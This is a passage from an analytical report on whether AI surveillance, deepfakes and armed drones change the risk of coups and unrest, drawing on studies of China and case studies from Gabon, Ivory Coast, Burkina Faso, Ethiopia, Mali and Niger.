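Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, first asked whether unrest leads governments to buy the technology. Purchases rose substantially in the quarter after unrest. Some other local change could have caused both, so they repeated the analysis using unrest predicted from the weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious connection to police budgets, and found a similar result. The same places also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests that the police meant to use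 the software.

It is harder to establish whether the purchases then reduced unrest. Police buy the most equipment where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make the cameras look useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest prefectures (the administrative level below the province) had in weather that usually brings people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI than in those where they had less. Government AI bought for other purposes had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

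Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. If the police can identify protesters from an office and arrest them at home, a ruler needs fewer men willing to confront a crowd. In Uganda in 2026, though, soldiers still did much of the repression in person.

The study can't show how AI affects coups, because it compares areas within China, which had no coup attempts in the period, and removing local officials would not count as a coup as defined here. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

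### Who buys the technology

Chinese firms that won police contracts after local unrest became three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched news reports and company announcements and found 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021, with 136 importing countries. China accounted for 250 of the deals and the United States for 215.

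Autocracies and weak democracies had made an average of 2.2 surveillance AI deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, compared with 1.6 and 2.4 for mature democracies. Mature democracies therefore bought more surveillance AI in total, and the finding that less democratic governments favour it depends on a comparison with their purchases of other advanced technology, such as robots. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, but they did not buy more of the other technologies in those years. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

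These purchases also coincided with a decline in the countries' political institutions. That fits the idea that rulers buy surveillance AI as part of a wider effort to hold on to power, but it doesn't show that the technology caused the decline. The data cover sales but not whether anyone used the cameras. The main analysis includes only the 100 largest economies, which leaves out very small states such as the Comoros.

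*The Digital Dictators* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, 2020) compares digital repression with regime survival, using experts' ratings of how far governments censor and monitor digital communication. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. Dictatorships that used it also faced fewer protests. But regimes can collapse through elections or uprisings as well as coups, so the result doesn't isolate coup risk. Secure regimes may also have more money to spend on technology.

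So far, there have been too few coups to test directly whether camera networks reduce the risk. If 40 states had each used camera networks for eight years, the 3.2 per cent annual risk in the table would imply about ten coup attempts in total. If the cameras cut that risk to 2.6 per cent, there would be about eight, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### False alarms and missed threats

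A state that screens its whole population has to set a threshold that balances false alarms against missed threats, as Turkey did with its officers, but on a far larger scale. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 others, some of whom may become opponents if the government punishes them.

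Anastasopoulos and Lian don't expect better models to remove the problem, because real threats will stay rare, citizens will keep changing their behaviour once they learn what the system detects, and officials adjust the numbers to please their superiors. Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe governments switching suddenly from strict control to relaxation, as China did in 2022. Chinese officials had used health codes on people's phones to confine them during the pandemic, and some in Henan province reportedly turned the codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest. Public anger at the restrictions grew into demonstrations in several cities, and the government dropped most of the rules.

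This argument is stronger against systems that try to predict who will cause trouble than against cameras that identify people who have already joined a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify known individuals in controlled settings. The Chinese data concern face recognition, which police can use for this simpler task of identification. So AI may well reduce unrest even if it is poor at predicting who will rebel.

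A weak state also has trouble keeping the equipment running. A camera is useful only if it has power, a working data link and a functioning control room. If each works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three work at once 73 per cent of the time. Unwanted Witness cites an article that called an earlier set of spy cameras, put up in Kampala for a Commonwealth summit, a "mere scarecrow".

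Uganda's digital number plates, which the government introduced to track vehicles, raise similar doubts. Two ministers disagreed before a parliamentary committee about whether the tracking works, according to The Independent Uganda's *Katumba, Otafiire disagree over functionality of ITMS tracking system* (2026). Kahinda Otafiire, the minister who doubted it, is a retired major general who once ran the ministry of internal affairs.

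Poor data limits some kinds of surveillance more than others. Slightly less than half of Ugandans own a smartphone, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Uganda's Digital Duel Reveals the Latest Election Manipulation Tactics* (2026), so phone monitoring misses many people. But the government stores citizens' photographs and fingerprints, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* (2026), and the police could use such photographs for face recognition if they can get access to them.

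Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate how well their systems work. Huawei has credited its Nairobi system with a 46 per cent fall in regional crime, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. Wakabi says there is no compelling evidence from any of the 11 countries that the systems reduce crime. A ruler who believes the suppliers' claims may overestimate how much the systems protect him.

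### Anger that the ruler cannot see

Cameras can deter people even when they don't work, as long as people believe they do. But people who fear the cameras also hide what they think and pretend to be loyal, which makes the country look calmer than it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that this can mislead the ruler. Protests are unpleasant for a president, but he can learn from them where he is unpopular and still have time to make concessions.

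With less open dissent, the ruler has to rely on other people's reports. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) makes this point about censorship. A government that suppresses independent information can become dependent on regional officials or the security services, who may use that position for their own ends. The paper also notes that autocrats face two main dangers, a revolt from below and a coup from within. Surveillance of the public reduces the danger of revolt but may strengthen the people best placed to carry out a coup.

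Officers may even know better than the president how unpopular he is, because soldiers, relatives and neighbours complain to them in private. If he doesn't know what they know, he may provoke them or fail to protect himself in time. This danger is plausible, but none of these studies measures how often it occurs.

Camera networks also create dependence on the supplier. Semafor reports that Chinese banks often lend the money for these systems on condition that the buyer uses Chinese equipment, and that one of the suppliers then builds and services the control centre. If the supplier stopped maintaining street cameras, a president would have less information, but his guard would still be armed.

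### Which protests the cameras can stop

The Chinese findings are good evidence that face recognition can reduce local unrest, and they should count for more than a theoretical argument that the technology must fail. But China has reliable electricity, a large police force and officials who can act on what the cameras record. The effect in Uganda is probably smaller, and nobody has measured it.

The effect is also likely to depend on the size of the crowd. Suppose the police can arrest 500 people after a protest. Each participant then faces a 50 per cent risk of arrest if 1,000 people attend, but only a 0.5 per cent risk if 100,000 do. Cameras should therefore discourage small protests more than very large ones. Iran installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code after the protests of 2022, but in January 2026 it still faced its largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian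 attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence.

People who expect surveillance may also organise differently. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* describes five weeks of fieldwork in Kampala, including interviews with 13 activists who oppose an oil pipeline. They and their colleagues, mostly students, plan small protests in secret. Surveillance had not ended their activism, but a general can learn very little from protests this small about how many people want the president removed.

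Mass protests are the most likely to encourage a coup, and cameras are least effective against them once they have begun. Cameras may still prevent some by stopping small protests from growing. If one starts anyway, the president has to find soldiers who will confront it, and those soldiers and their officers may decide to remove him instead.

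## Gabon, 2019: a suspected fake video and an attempted coup

Signs that a president is seriously ill can persuade officers that he is weak, just as large protests can. In Gabon, a small oil producer in Central Africa, the sign was a video of the president that some critics took for a deepfake, a video or recording made or altered with AI. Soldiers tried to seize power a week later. Many accounts link the attempt to the suspected deepfake, but the soldiers never called the video a fake in their broadcast.

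### The New Year address

Ali Bongo, whose family had ruled since 1967, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and spent the following months abroad. The government admitted the stroke only on 9 December, and had published little more than a few photographs and a silent video of him, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). Some people said he was dead. On 31 December he gave his usual New Year address, this time from Gabon's embassy in Morocco.

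Bongo slurred some of his words and did not move his right arm, according to allAfrica's *Gabon* (2019). Critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the normal rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against Bongo, called the video a deepfake and said Bongo's eyes moved out of sync with his jaw. The government also had a motive to lie, because the constitution required an election within 60 days if Bongo was unfit to rule, and the ruling party may not have had a candidate ready.

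Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told Mother Jones that something looked wrong but that he couldn't reach a firm conclusion. Deeptrace, a company that detected fake videos, thought the address was not a deepfake but could not be certain either. That September, Deeptrace's report *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) stated that later forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance mainly to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

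Such analysis can't prove that a video is genuine, partly because compression can hide traces of editing. But Bongo later appeared in public, and a stroke would explain both his arm and his speech. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who believed the government was hiding how ill Bongo was, gave that explanation at the time.

The suspicion lasted anyway. Almost a year later, Julie Owono, who ran the digital-rights group Internet Without Borders, said some people thought an impersonator might be governing the country, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty* (2019). Her group's *Gabon* reported that the government had censored almost every online news site that criticised the secrecy about the president's health. The Gabonese therefore had few independent reports to compare with the official ones.

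### What the soldiers said and did

Early on 7 January 2019, soldiers took over the state radio station in Libreville, the capital. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang of the Republican Guard, read a statement, which Financial Afrik (2019) printed in full. He said the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, and accused the people around Bongo of displaying a sick man who had lost several of his physical and mental faculties.

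This complaint makes sense only if the man on the screen was really Bongo. The statement therefore doesn't support the common version of the story, repeated in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021), that the military believed the video was fake. The suspicion may still have encouraged the soldiers by adding to public distrust of the government, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

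Ondo Obiang also blamed the country's rulers for the killing of young people after the 2016 election. At the soldiers' trial in 2021, their lawyers said they had wanted to stop the president's brother Frédéric, then the head of the main intelligence service, from taking power by force, according to a news report archived by CIMPLE (2021). Ondo Obiang had not mentioned this motive in his broadcast, and defendants facing life in prison had reason to present themselves as loyal.

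The broadcast was a poor way to win over uncommitted units. Singh would expect a successful plotter to present the outcome as settled, but Ondo Obiang asked ordinary soldiers to arm themselves and join him, which showed that he still needed them. He also accused officers from the generals down of putting their own interests first, so the commanders whose support he needed had reason to fear his victory.

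About 300 people came out in support, but security forces soon dispersed them and the authorities cut the internet, according to Credendo's *Gabon*. Financial Afrik's log shows the army's senior commanders meeting government leaders in person at the National Assembly three and a half hours after the soldiers took the station. Half an hour later, the government announced that a special unit had stormed the station and arrested four of the soldiers. Security forces later found Ondo Obiang hiding under a bed nearby, and two of his men died, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019). Whatever people thought of the video, the coup was unlikely to succeed because its leader was a lieutenant with only a few men and no backing from senior officers.

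Officers of the presidential guard overthrew and arrested Bongo in August 2023. He recorded a short video in English asking his friends to "make noise", but the generals joined the plotters without a fight, according to Financial Afrik (2023). The video was genuine, but it could do little once the generals had chosen a side, unlike the Turkish president's video call in 2016, which aired while the outcome was still in doubt.

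### How a video could change a commander's decision

A fake video can make people believe that power has changed hands, but people can also dismiss a real video because they think it is fake. Someone caught in a real recording can exploit that doubt by claiming the recording is AI-generated, and researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend.

Consider the commander of a garrison outside the capital on the morning of a coup. How far a video should change the commander's mind depends on how much more likely it is to appear if its message is true than if it is false. Let *p* be the commander's belief in the message beforehand, *t* the chance that such a video would appear if the message were true, and *f* the chance that it would appear if the message were false. After watching it, the commander's belief should be

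*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Message of the video | Are fakes common? | Belief before | Appears if true | Appears if false | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The high command has joined the coup | No | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| The high command has joined the coup | Yes | 20% | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| The president is alive and free | No | 40% | 90% | 5% | 92% |
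| The president is alive and free | Yes | 40% | 90% | 60% | 50% |

Suppose the commander expects whichever side has the high command to win, and will join the coup only if it looks more than 75 per cent likely to succeed. When fakes are rare, the first video persuades them to join, even if it is fake. The same video leaves them far below that threshold when fakes are common, but a genuine message from the president also reassures them much less.

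General distrust therefore helps whichever side wins if uncommitted troops stay in their barracks. This is usually the government if the plotters have seized only a radio station, but the plotters if they already hold the president and the palace.

An officer who recognises a video as fake may still act on it if they expect others to believe it. This could make a crude fake more dangerous than its quality suggests, although nobody has documented this happening in a coup.

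The closest real test of how soldiers respond to a fake video came during the war in Ukraine. In March 2022, as *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) recounts, somebody used a hacked Ukrainian news site to post a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms. Zelensky quickly answered with a real video, and the army fought on. But Ukrainian soldiers had strong reasons to doubt an order to surrender, whereas officers in an unstable country may find news of a coup easy to believe.

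Sudan offers better evidence that people reject real videos. After civil war began there in 2023, army supporters spread claims that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that all later footage of him was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) cites a survey in which 378 people had heard these claims and then seen a video of him. Of these, 47.4 per cent distrusted the video or were unsure about it.

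However, people did not reject everything. When the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing but genuine recording of him was AI-generated, only 1.9 per cent of the 105 comments that Mohamed analysed accepted his excuse. About 82 per cent of 106 comments on a real deepfake of the army's leader expressed distrust, but mostly because of who had posted it or because it clashed with the commenters' politics, and few mentioned AI. These were the most-liked comments on social media, so they are a weak guide to public opinion and an even weaker one to what officers would do. But they suggest that an officer's existing loyalties would affect which videos he believed.

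### False coups in Ivory Coast and France

In May 2025 millions of people saw posts about a coup in Ivory Coast that never happened. The rumour followed a clash on 19 May at the offices of a taxi drivers' insurer in Abidjan, the largest city. The earliest popular post the BBC found came that day from a pro-government activist in Burkina Faso with 200,000 TikTok followers, according to Legalbrief. Another main account belonged to a Turkish political activist in South Africa, whose posts drew over six million views, according to CJID's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened*.

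The BBC's *Why 'pan-Africanist' influencers pushed rumours of a coup* notes that some of the material was AI-generated, but much of it was old footage with new captions. One clip showed Ivorians celebrating a football victory, and another showed the 2011 arrest of a former president. Several accounts also claimed that the government had shut down the internet, which gave them an explanation for why nobody in the country was confirming the story.

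The rumour forced the government to issue denials, and two Nigerian publications reported 33 deaths that had not occurred. There is no sign that any Ivorian soldiers acted on it. Most of the posts were in English, while Ivory Coast's official language is French. Within hours, the army also released a video of its supposedly murdered chief at a public event, and President Alassane Ouattara attended a ceremony on 22 May. The story would have been harder to disprove if he had been abroad and out of sight for months, as Bongo was.

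On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a fake news report, made with AI, about a colonel seizing power in Paris. Euronews' *Paris taken by a coup* (2025) puts its views at more than 12 million, while Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* puts them at more than 16 million. The teenager wanted advertising money and made seven euros, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025).

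The video caused no unrest among French soldiers, who could see for themselves that nothing had happened. But it misled one African president, who was worried enough to check with President Emmanuel Macron, whom the video showed as overthrown.

### Praise for Burkina Faso's ruler

Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup, has benefited from a large amount of AI-made praise. In 2025, fake clips showed Beyoncé and Pope Leo XIV celebrating him. One fake speech more than 25 minutes long received 626,000 likes on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*. The junta spreads some of this material itself, with help from online activists known as the "Rapid-Intervention Communication Battalion". Other people make it too. HumAngle's *The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints* traced seven fake speeches to three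 YouTube channels and found signs that they came from Europe.

Officers who believed that the public adored Traoré might expect crowds to resist a coup and so be less willing to join one. But they live in Burkina Faso and can judge his popularity from their own soldiers and families. A resident of the capital told AFP (2026) that enthusiasm for him had faded.

Stories about foiled plots may frighten plotters, but they also show discontented officers that others want Traoré gone. In April 2025 Burkina Faso's junta said it had stopped a coup planned in Ivory Coast (Jones 2025, *Burkina Faso junta says it foiled coup attempt*). Two months later an AI-made video showed a supposed aide describing a €500,000 bribe to kill Traoré, according to DUBAWA. Traoré was still in power in October 2026, but nobody has shown that the videos helped to keep him there.

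### Whether fabricated announcements make coups easier

A fake video of a general might lend junior plotters some of the authority they lack. One person can make a convincing video cheaply, so making one adds little risk that someone will reveal the plot. But plotters would still need as many soldiers to hold a palace, and they couldn't use the video to command troops who know their real commander.

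Officers can also check what a video claims. In the first row of the table, a video raised the commander's belief to 80 per cent. Suppose the commander then phones a colleague at headquarters, who says that the high command is still loyal. If the commander had a 70 per cent chance of hearing this if it were true and a 5 per cent chance if it were false, the commander's belief falls to 22 per cent, almost where it started.

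Phone calls are less reliable now that AI can imitate voices. The deepfake of Sudan's army leader, for instance, was a cloned voice. Officers who know each other well can ask questions that a stranger couldn't answer, or meet face to face, as Gabon's commanders did. But checking takes time, so a false announcement might matter in the first hour, before commanders reach one another, and then lose its effect.

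Military authorities already have experience denying fakes. In June 2026 Nigeria's defence headquarters disowned a fabricated video of the country's military chiefs, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). A month later Africa Check (2026) exposed a forged post in which Uganda's army commander appeared to announce that he had overthrown his father, President Museveni.

Rulers can use the same tools. A government could fake a reassuring speech by a sick president, as Bongo's critics suspected, or a video of plotters surrendering. If officers found out, they would have little reason to believe the government's next broadcast. A ruler also depends on the staff who control his public appearances and on foreign companies that decide what stays online. Facebook told Macron that the false coup report did not break its rules. The president of a weak state probably has less influence over such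 a company than Macron, and may cut off the internet instead. That also stops his denials from reaching people.

As fakes become more common, each one should persuade fewer people. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record* (2026) shows that the number of fakes is still growing in Europe. For now, fabricated announcements seem to help plotters only modestly in the first hours of a coup, mostly where the ruler is already missing or ill. Over time, they may do more to make people doubt genuine broadcasts from both sides.

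### Evidence about soldiers

View counts can't answer this question because they don't show who watched. A video with 12 million views may have reached no garrison commander, and sending a video to just thirty officers in a private messaging group could matter a great deal.

Better evidence would be a timestamped record of an officer receiving a false announcement and then moving troops, or holding them back, before learning the truth. Court files, interviews like Singh's in Ghana, or messages like those from the Turkish plotters' WhatsApp group could provide it. The evidence would be stronger if similar units that had not seen the announcement behaved differently. To show that disbelief mattered, researchers would need to find officers who ignored a genuine message from the president because they thought it was fake, and who would otherwise have obeyed it.

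Researchers could also show some serving officers a realistic announcement, warn half of that group that it might be fake, and ask what they would expect other commanders to do. The answers would show how a video changes expectations, but officers answering a survey face none of the danger of a real coup. An army that feared its own officers would probably also refuse to allow the experiment.

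## Ethiopia, 2021: armed drones in place of infantry

A ruler who faces rebels usually needs a large army whose officers know how to fight. Such an army can also overthrow him, and in Paine's model it may stand aside when the rebels arrive. Armed drones might reduce this dependence. If a few aircraft can stop a rebel army, the ruler needs fewer soldiers and has less reason to promote capable generals he doesn't trust. Ethiopia is a good test because in late 2021 rebels came close to the capital, Addis Ababa, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed drove them back with the help of drones he had recently acquired abroad.

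Human crews flew these drones remotely and chose what to hit, so the case can show what happens when a few operators do work that once took many soldiers. It is only indirect evidence about fully autonomous weapons, which would need nobody to choose the target.

### The march on Addis Ababa

The war began in November 2020 in Tigray, a northern region whose ruling party had dominated Ethiopia's government until Abiy took office in 2018. Eritrea's army fought on Abiy's side, and the United Arab Emirates joined him within weeks. American diplomats described a small fleet of drones with Emirati pilots (Zelalem, *Deadly Skies*, 2025). The Emirates already had an air base at Assab in Eritrea, where observers had spotted what was probably a Chinese-made drone in 2015 (Bellingcat, *Are Emirati Armed Drones Supporting Ethiopia from an Eritrean Air Base?*, 2020).

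The Emirati strikes stopped in January 2021 under American pressure, according to The Irish Times' *Foreign drones tip the balance in Ethiopia’s civil war*. By the middle of the year, the Tigrayans had retaken much of their region and were pushing south. The loss of the drones may not have caused this, because Tigrayan recruitment had also soared. But foreign governments had decided to end Abiy's drone support.

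He then built his own drone fleet. In August 2021 he signed a military pact with Turkey, which makes the Bayraktar TB2, and acquired Iranian Mohajer-6 and Chinese Wing Loong drones. A flight tracker cited by Zelalem counted 51 suspicious cargo flights to Ethiopia that September and October, 45 from the Emirates and 6 from Iran. A TB2 costs about $5 million, compared with $10 million to $40 million for the fighter jets Ethiopia flies. The Iranian drones made little difference at first. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), in *Missed Opportunities*, thought their cameras and munitions were too poor to change the course of the war.

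In October an Ethiopian offensive failed badly, and the Tigrayans counterattacked in coordination with another rebel force, the Oromo Liberation Army (Horton, *Ethiopia's Tigray Defense Forces Advance Toward Addis Ababa*). By late November they were approaching Debre Birhan, a city about 140 kilometres from the capital, and embassies were sending their citizens home. The advance stopped there. "At one time, there were 10 drones in the sky," the Tigrayan general Tsadkan Gebretensae told the New York Times, in the article The Irish Times reprinted. By mid-December the Tigrayans had retreated about 430 kilometres by road. Their leader told the United Nations that foreign drones were among the reasons for the withdrawal.

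### How much the drones mattered

Zelalem concludes that Addis Ababa would almost certainly have fallen without the drones. But Abiy had also urged citizens to enlist and promised to lead from the front, and Crisis Group credits federal troops and allied regional forces as well as the drones. The recruits and the larger drone fleet arrived at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more. The participants' accounts don't settle the question either. Abiy praised the heroism of his soldiers, while Tsadkan, a general in retreat, blamed the drones, which was less embarrassing than admitting he had been outfought.

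Alex de Waal, who directs the World Peace Foundation, gives the most specific account in Quillette's *Drones over Ethiopia* (2022). He thinks the drones were crucial, but mainly because they cut the rebels' supplies. A single paved road led south from Tigray to the front, and in December about a dozen drones at a time patrolled it and fired at trucks. A TB2 carries up to four missiles, so a dozen TB2s would have had at most 48. That many missiles would hurt an army of many thousands far more by hitting the trucks that bring its food and ammunition than by hitting its soldiers. If de Waal is right, the rebels became more vulnerable as they advanced, because their supply route grew longer.

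This fits a more general argument. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull (2025), in *The Myth of the Gamechanger*, studied Mali, Chad and Sudan and concluded that drones give a government a clear strategic advantage only if three things are true:

- the enemy has neither drones of its own nor the means to shoot them down
- the enemy fights in the open
- the terrain offers few places to hide

The Tigrayans on the highway came close to meeting all three conditions. They had few air defences that could reach high-flying drones, as Mitzer and Oliemans (2022) note in *Recap*, and they couldn't supply an army that size without using the road. Once they were back in their mountains, only the first condition still held. The government attacked again in August 2022, with drones playing a central role, but it took heavy losses and signed a peace agreement that November. Drones have also failed to dislodge the rebels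 in Oromia and those in Amhara, where another war began in 2023.

*The drone revolution?* sets out a more sceptical view, in which new weapons only multiply the strength of an army that already manoeuvres well. The events of late 2021 are hard to reconcile with the strict version of this view, because Ethiopia's army was poorly led and had been losing for months. But the army still needed soldiers to retake the towns, and Abiy was calling for more of them, so the drones helped his infantry rather than replacing it. They may even have prolonged his need for it, since Zelalem argues that the victory encouraged the government to keep fighting when it might have negotiated.

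### The army chief and his bodyguard

Abiy's government faced other dangers besides rebels. On the evening of 22 June 2019, gunmen killed the president of the Amhara region and two advisers. Later that night, according to Crisis Group, the chief of staff of Ethiopia's armed forces, General Seare Mekonnen, was killed at home in Addis Ababa, reportedly by a bodyguard. DW's *Ethiopia army chief killed amid failed coup* (2019) reported that Abiy's office accused General Asamnew Tsige, the head of security in Amhara, of trying to overthrow the regional government. The Economist's *Killings and claims of an attempted putsch rock Ethiopia* treated this as the government's claim. Even if the claim is true, an attack on a regional government is not a coup attempt under this report's definition.

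Drones would have been useless that night because the bodyguard was already in the house, too close to his target for a missile strike. A ruler with a large drone fleet therefore still has to trust his bodyguards. Drones might have deterred Asamnew from marching a force to the capital, but he is not accused of trying to do that.

### Whom a ruler with drones has to trust

Suppose that drones did let a ruler make do with a much smaller army. Ethiopia never reached that point, so what follows is inference.

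The ruler would face fewer soldiers who had spent months at the front watching friends die, and fewer who were armed and unpaid. There would also be fewer generals with victories and devoted troops behind them, and these are the officers best able to lead a coup.

He would instead have pilots, technicians and armourers at one or two air bases. A group this small is easier to watch than an army, since even an inaccurate loyalty test would produce few false suspects among, say, 200 people. He could also afford to pay them very well. But a plot among them could be small, and so easier to keep secret.

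Each commander would also matter more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each commander has a 5 per cent chance of refusing orders in a crisis, independently of the others. A ruler with 20 brigades should expect to lose one and keep 19. If he relies instead on drones split evenly between two air bases, he has nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing at least half his strength, and a 1 in 400 chance of losing it all. With a single base, the chance of losing everything is 5 per cent. Assuming independence understates the risk with brigades, because commanders in a coup watch one another, and 20 brigades can change sides in a morning. A drone fleet makes such a cascade less dangerous but leaves the ruler more exposed to a single commander's refusal.

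The remaining people Abiy needs are foreigners. Emirati pilots flew the first strikes, and Turkish advisers and trainers came with the TB2s, according to Al Jazeera's *How armed drones may have helped turn the tide in Ethiopia’s war*. The Emirates had also trained Abiy's Republican Guard, so one foreign government had ties to both the soldiers closest to him and his air support. Foreign technicians are unlikely to want to govern Ethiopia, but their governments can call them home or stop deliveries. In 2021, the Emirati strikes halted in January, and Turkish officials said privately in December that they had frozen exports. Abiy reduced the risk by buying from several countries, but each model needs different spare parts, munitions and training.

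### Mali and Burkina Faso kept losing soldiers

Two military governments in West Africa have had longer to find out whether drones can make up for a weak army. Both are fighting JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, and one of them, Mali, is also fighting the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group.

Mali received its first TB2s in late 2022. By early 2025 it had at least eight, and perhaps seventeen, along with at least two of the larger Turkish Akinci drones. Kurtz and colleagues report 21 drone strikes in the year to September 2023 and 48 in the following year. The strikes caused 318 casualties over roughly the same period, about 60 per cent of them reportedly civilians. Burkina Faso also bought Turkish drones, and Zelalem cites at least 60 civilian deaths in drone strikes there in 2023.

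These armies have kept losing soldiers and ground, which suggests that drones cannot replace infantry. In May 2025 JNIM briefly seized two provincial capitals in Burkina Faso, Djibo and Diapaga, and that September it killed about 90 soldiers in one ambush, according to ACLED's *Economic warfare escalates as militants expand beyond the Sahel* (2025). The army does win some battles. On 30 June 2026 its ground troops and aircraft killed more than 400 attackers and lost three men, according to a Burkinabè newspaper account republished in allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026). Four days later JNIM killed about 50 soldiers and volunteers and looted several camps, allAfrica reported. The group was still raiding army positions in the last week of November, according to RFI's *Burkina Faso* (2026).

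Mali fared worse. In April 2026 JNIM and the FLA attacked across the country at once and captured the northern city of Kidal, and JNIM declared a siege of the capital, Bamako. Militant attacks killed 3,435 people in the first seven months of the year, 35 per cent more than in the same months of 2024, according to ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026). Local security sources said an attack on 10 September killed about 100 soldiers, allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports. The army and its Russian allies re-entered Kidal on 6 October, but only after the separatists had withdrawn, according to allAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026). A month later they had advanced no further into the region, allAfrica reported. JNIM taxes crops and cattle in parts of the countryside, according to Arab News' *Al Qaeda-linked militants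 curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (2026).

Most of the fighting in Mali doesn't meet the conditions that held on the Ethiopian highway. JNIM's fighters move in small groups over a huge area, and in the centre of the country they can hide among trees and villages. The army can't always tell them from civilians. The researcher Yvan Guichaoua calls the result "guilt by location" in *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026), an investigation that geolocated more than a dozen Malian strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026) reports that two apparent drone strikes in April and May 2026 killed 12 children and teenagers and 10 adults. In October activists said that another strike had killed at least 13 civilians, while the army said it had hit militants (ABC News, *Mali drone strike kills 13 civilians, activists say*, 2026).

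State forces and their allies killed 918 civilians in Mali and 523 in Burkina Faso in 2025, more than the jihadists killed in either country, according to Reuters' *Burkina, Mali troops kill more civilians than jihadists do, data shows* (2026). Drones caused only some of these deaths. Kurtz and colleagues note that civilian deaths from drone strikes help the jihadists recruit. A government that uses drones to reduce its need for soldiers may therefore end up needing more soldiers.

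To get more men after heavy casualties, Mali's high command began formalising its ties with militias that were already fighting the jihadists, according to Africa Intelligence's *With its northern offensive underway, Bamako seeks to bring armed groups onside* (2026). Drones were supposed to make a ruler less dependent on people like militia leaders, who have their own armed followers.

All this is strong evidence that drones don't free a ruler from needing an army, but they may still be useful. Nobody knows how Mali would have done without them, and one Malian officer said that "it's due to them that we are still holding on". State television regularly shows footage of strikes, and Kurtz and colleagues think the drones make the government more popular. Neither Mali nor Burkina Faso has had a successful coup since 2022. But officers know how many men they have lost, whatever appears on television,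 and ACLED warns that continued losses in Burkina Faso could create the same pressure for a coup that brought down earlier governments.

Drones suit Chad better because its rebels have no base inside the country and have to drive hundreds of kilometres across open desert to reach the capital. Chad bought Turkish drones in 2023, and in late 2024 it decided to end the military presence of France, whose warplanes had stopped a rebel column in 2019. It has replaced a foreign protector with a foreign supplier. In Kurtz and colleagues' account, no rebel column has yet seriously tested the new arrangement.

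### Rebels with drones

The Tigrayans had no drones in 2021. Rebels elsewhere now buy cheap commercial models and arm them. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) counted 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten. In March 2026 the FLA launched about 25 drones at a military camp in Gao. Many reports called this a swarm, but the paper uses that word only to mean a large coordinated launch and does not suggest that the drones acted autonomously.

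These small drones threaten the few sites from which a government flies its own, though they can't circle over a road for 20 hours as a TB2 can, and they don't let rebels hold a city. The FLA struck a TB2 control centre at Tessalit in September 2025, and rebels hit the one at Kidal during the assault of April 2026. That September, exploding drones struck a drone base at Sévaré in central Mali, according to allAfrica, which also reports that Mali has asked Morocco for more drones. About nine days later, at least four Russians died near Niono when their convoy was hit by an ambush that began with a drone attack, according to *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026).

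Jamming and interceptors can stop some of these attacks. But Lyammouri and Milnes found that when fighters on the ground follow the drones in, this equipment cannot replace ordinary troops around the perimeter. The ruler therefore still needs infantry to protect the air bases that were meant to reduce the need for it, and the officers who command those troops are stationed next to the ruler's most valuable weapons.

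## Niger, 2023 and 2026: the presidential guard, a mutiny and foreign drones

In August 2026 soldiers in Niger, a poor uranium-producing country east of Mali, mutinied against General Abdourahamane Tiani and seized the air base in the capital, Niamey, where the armed forces keep aircraft and drones. Tiani had taken power in July 2023, when the presidential guard he commanded overthrew the previous ruler. The guard helped keep him in power during the mutiny, this time with Russian support.

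### A coup by the president's own guard
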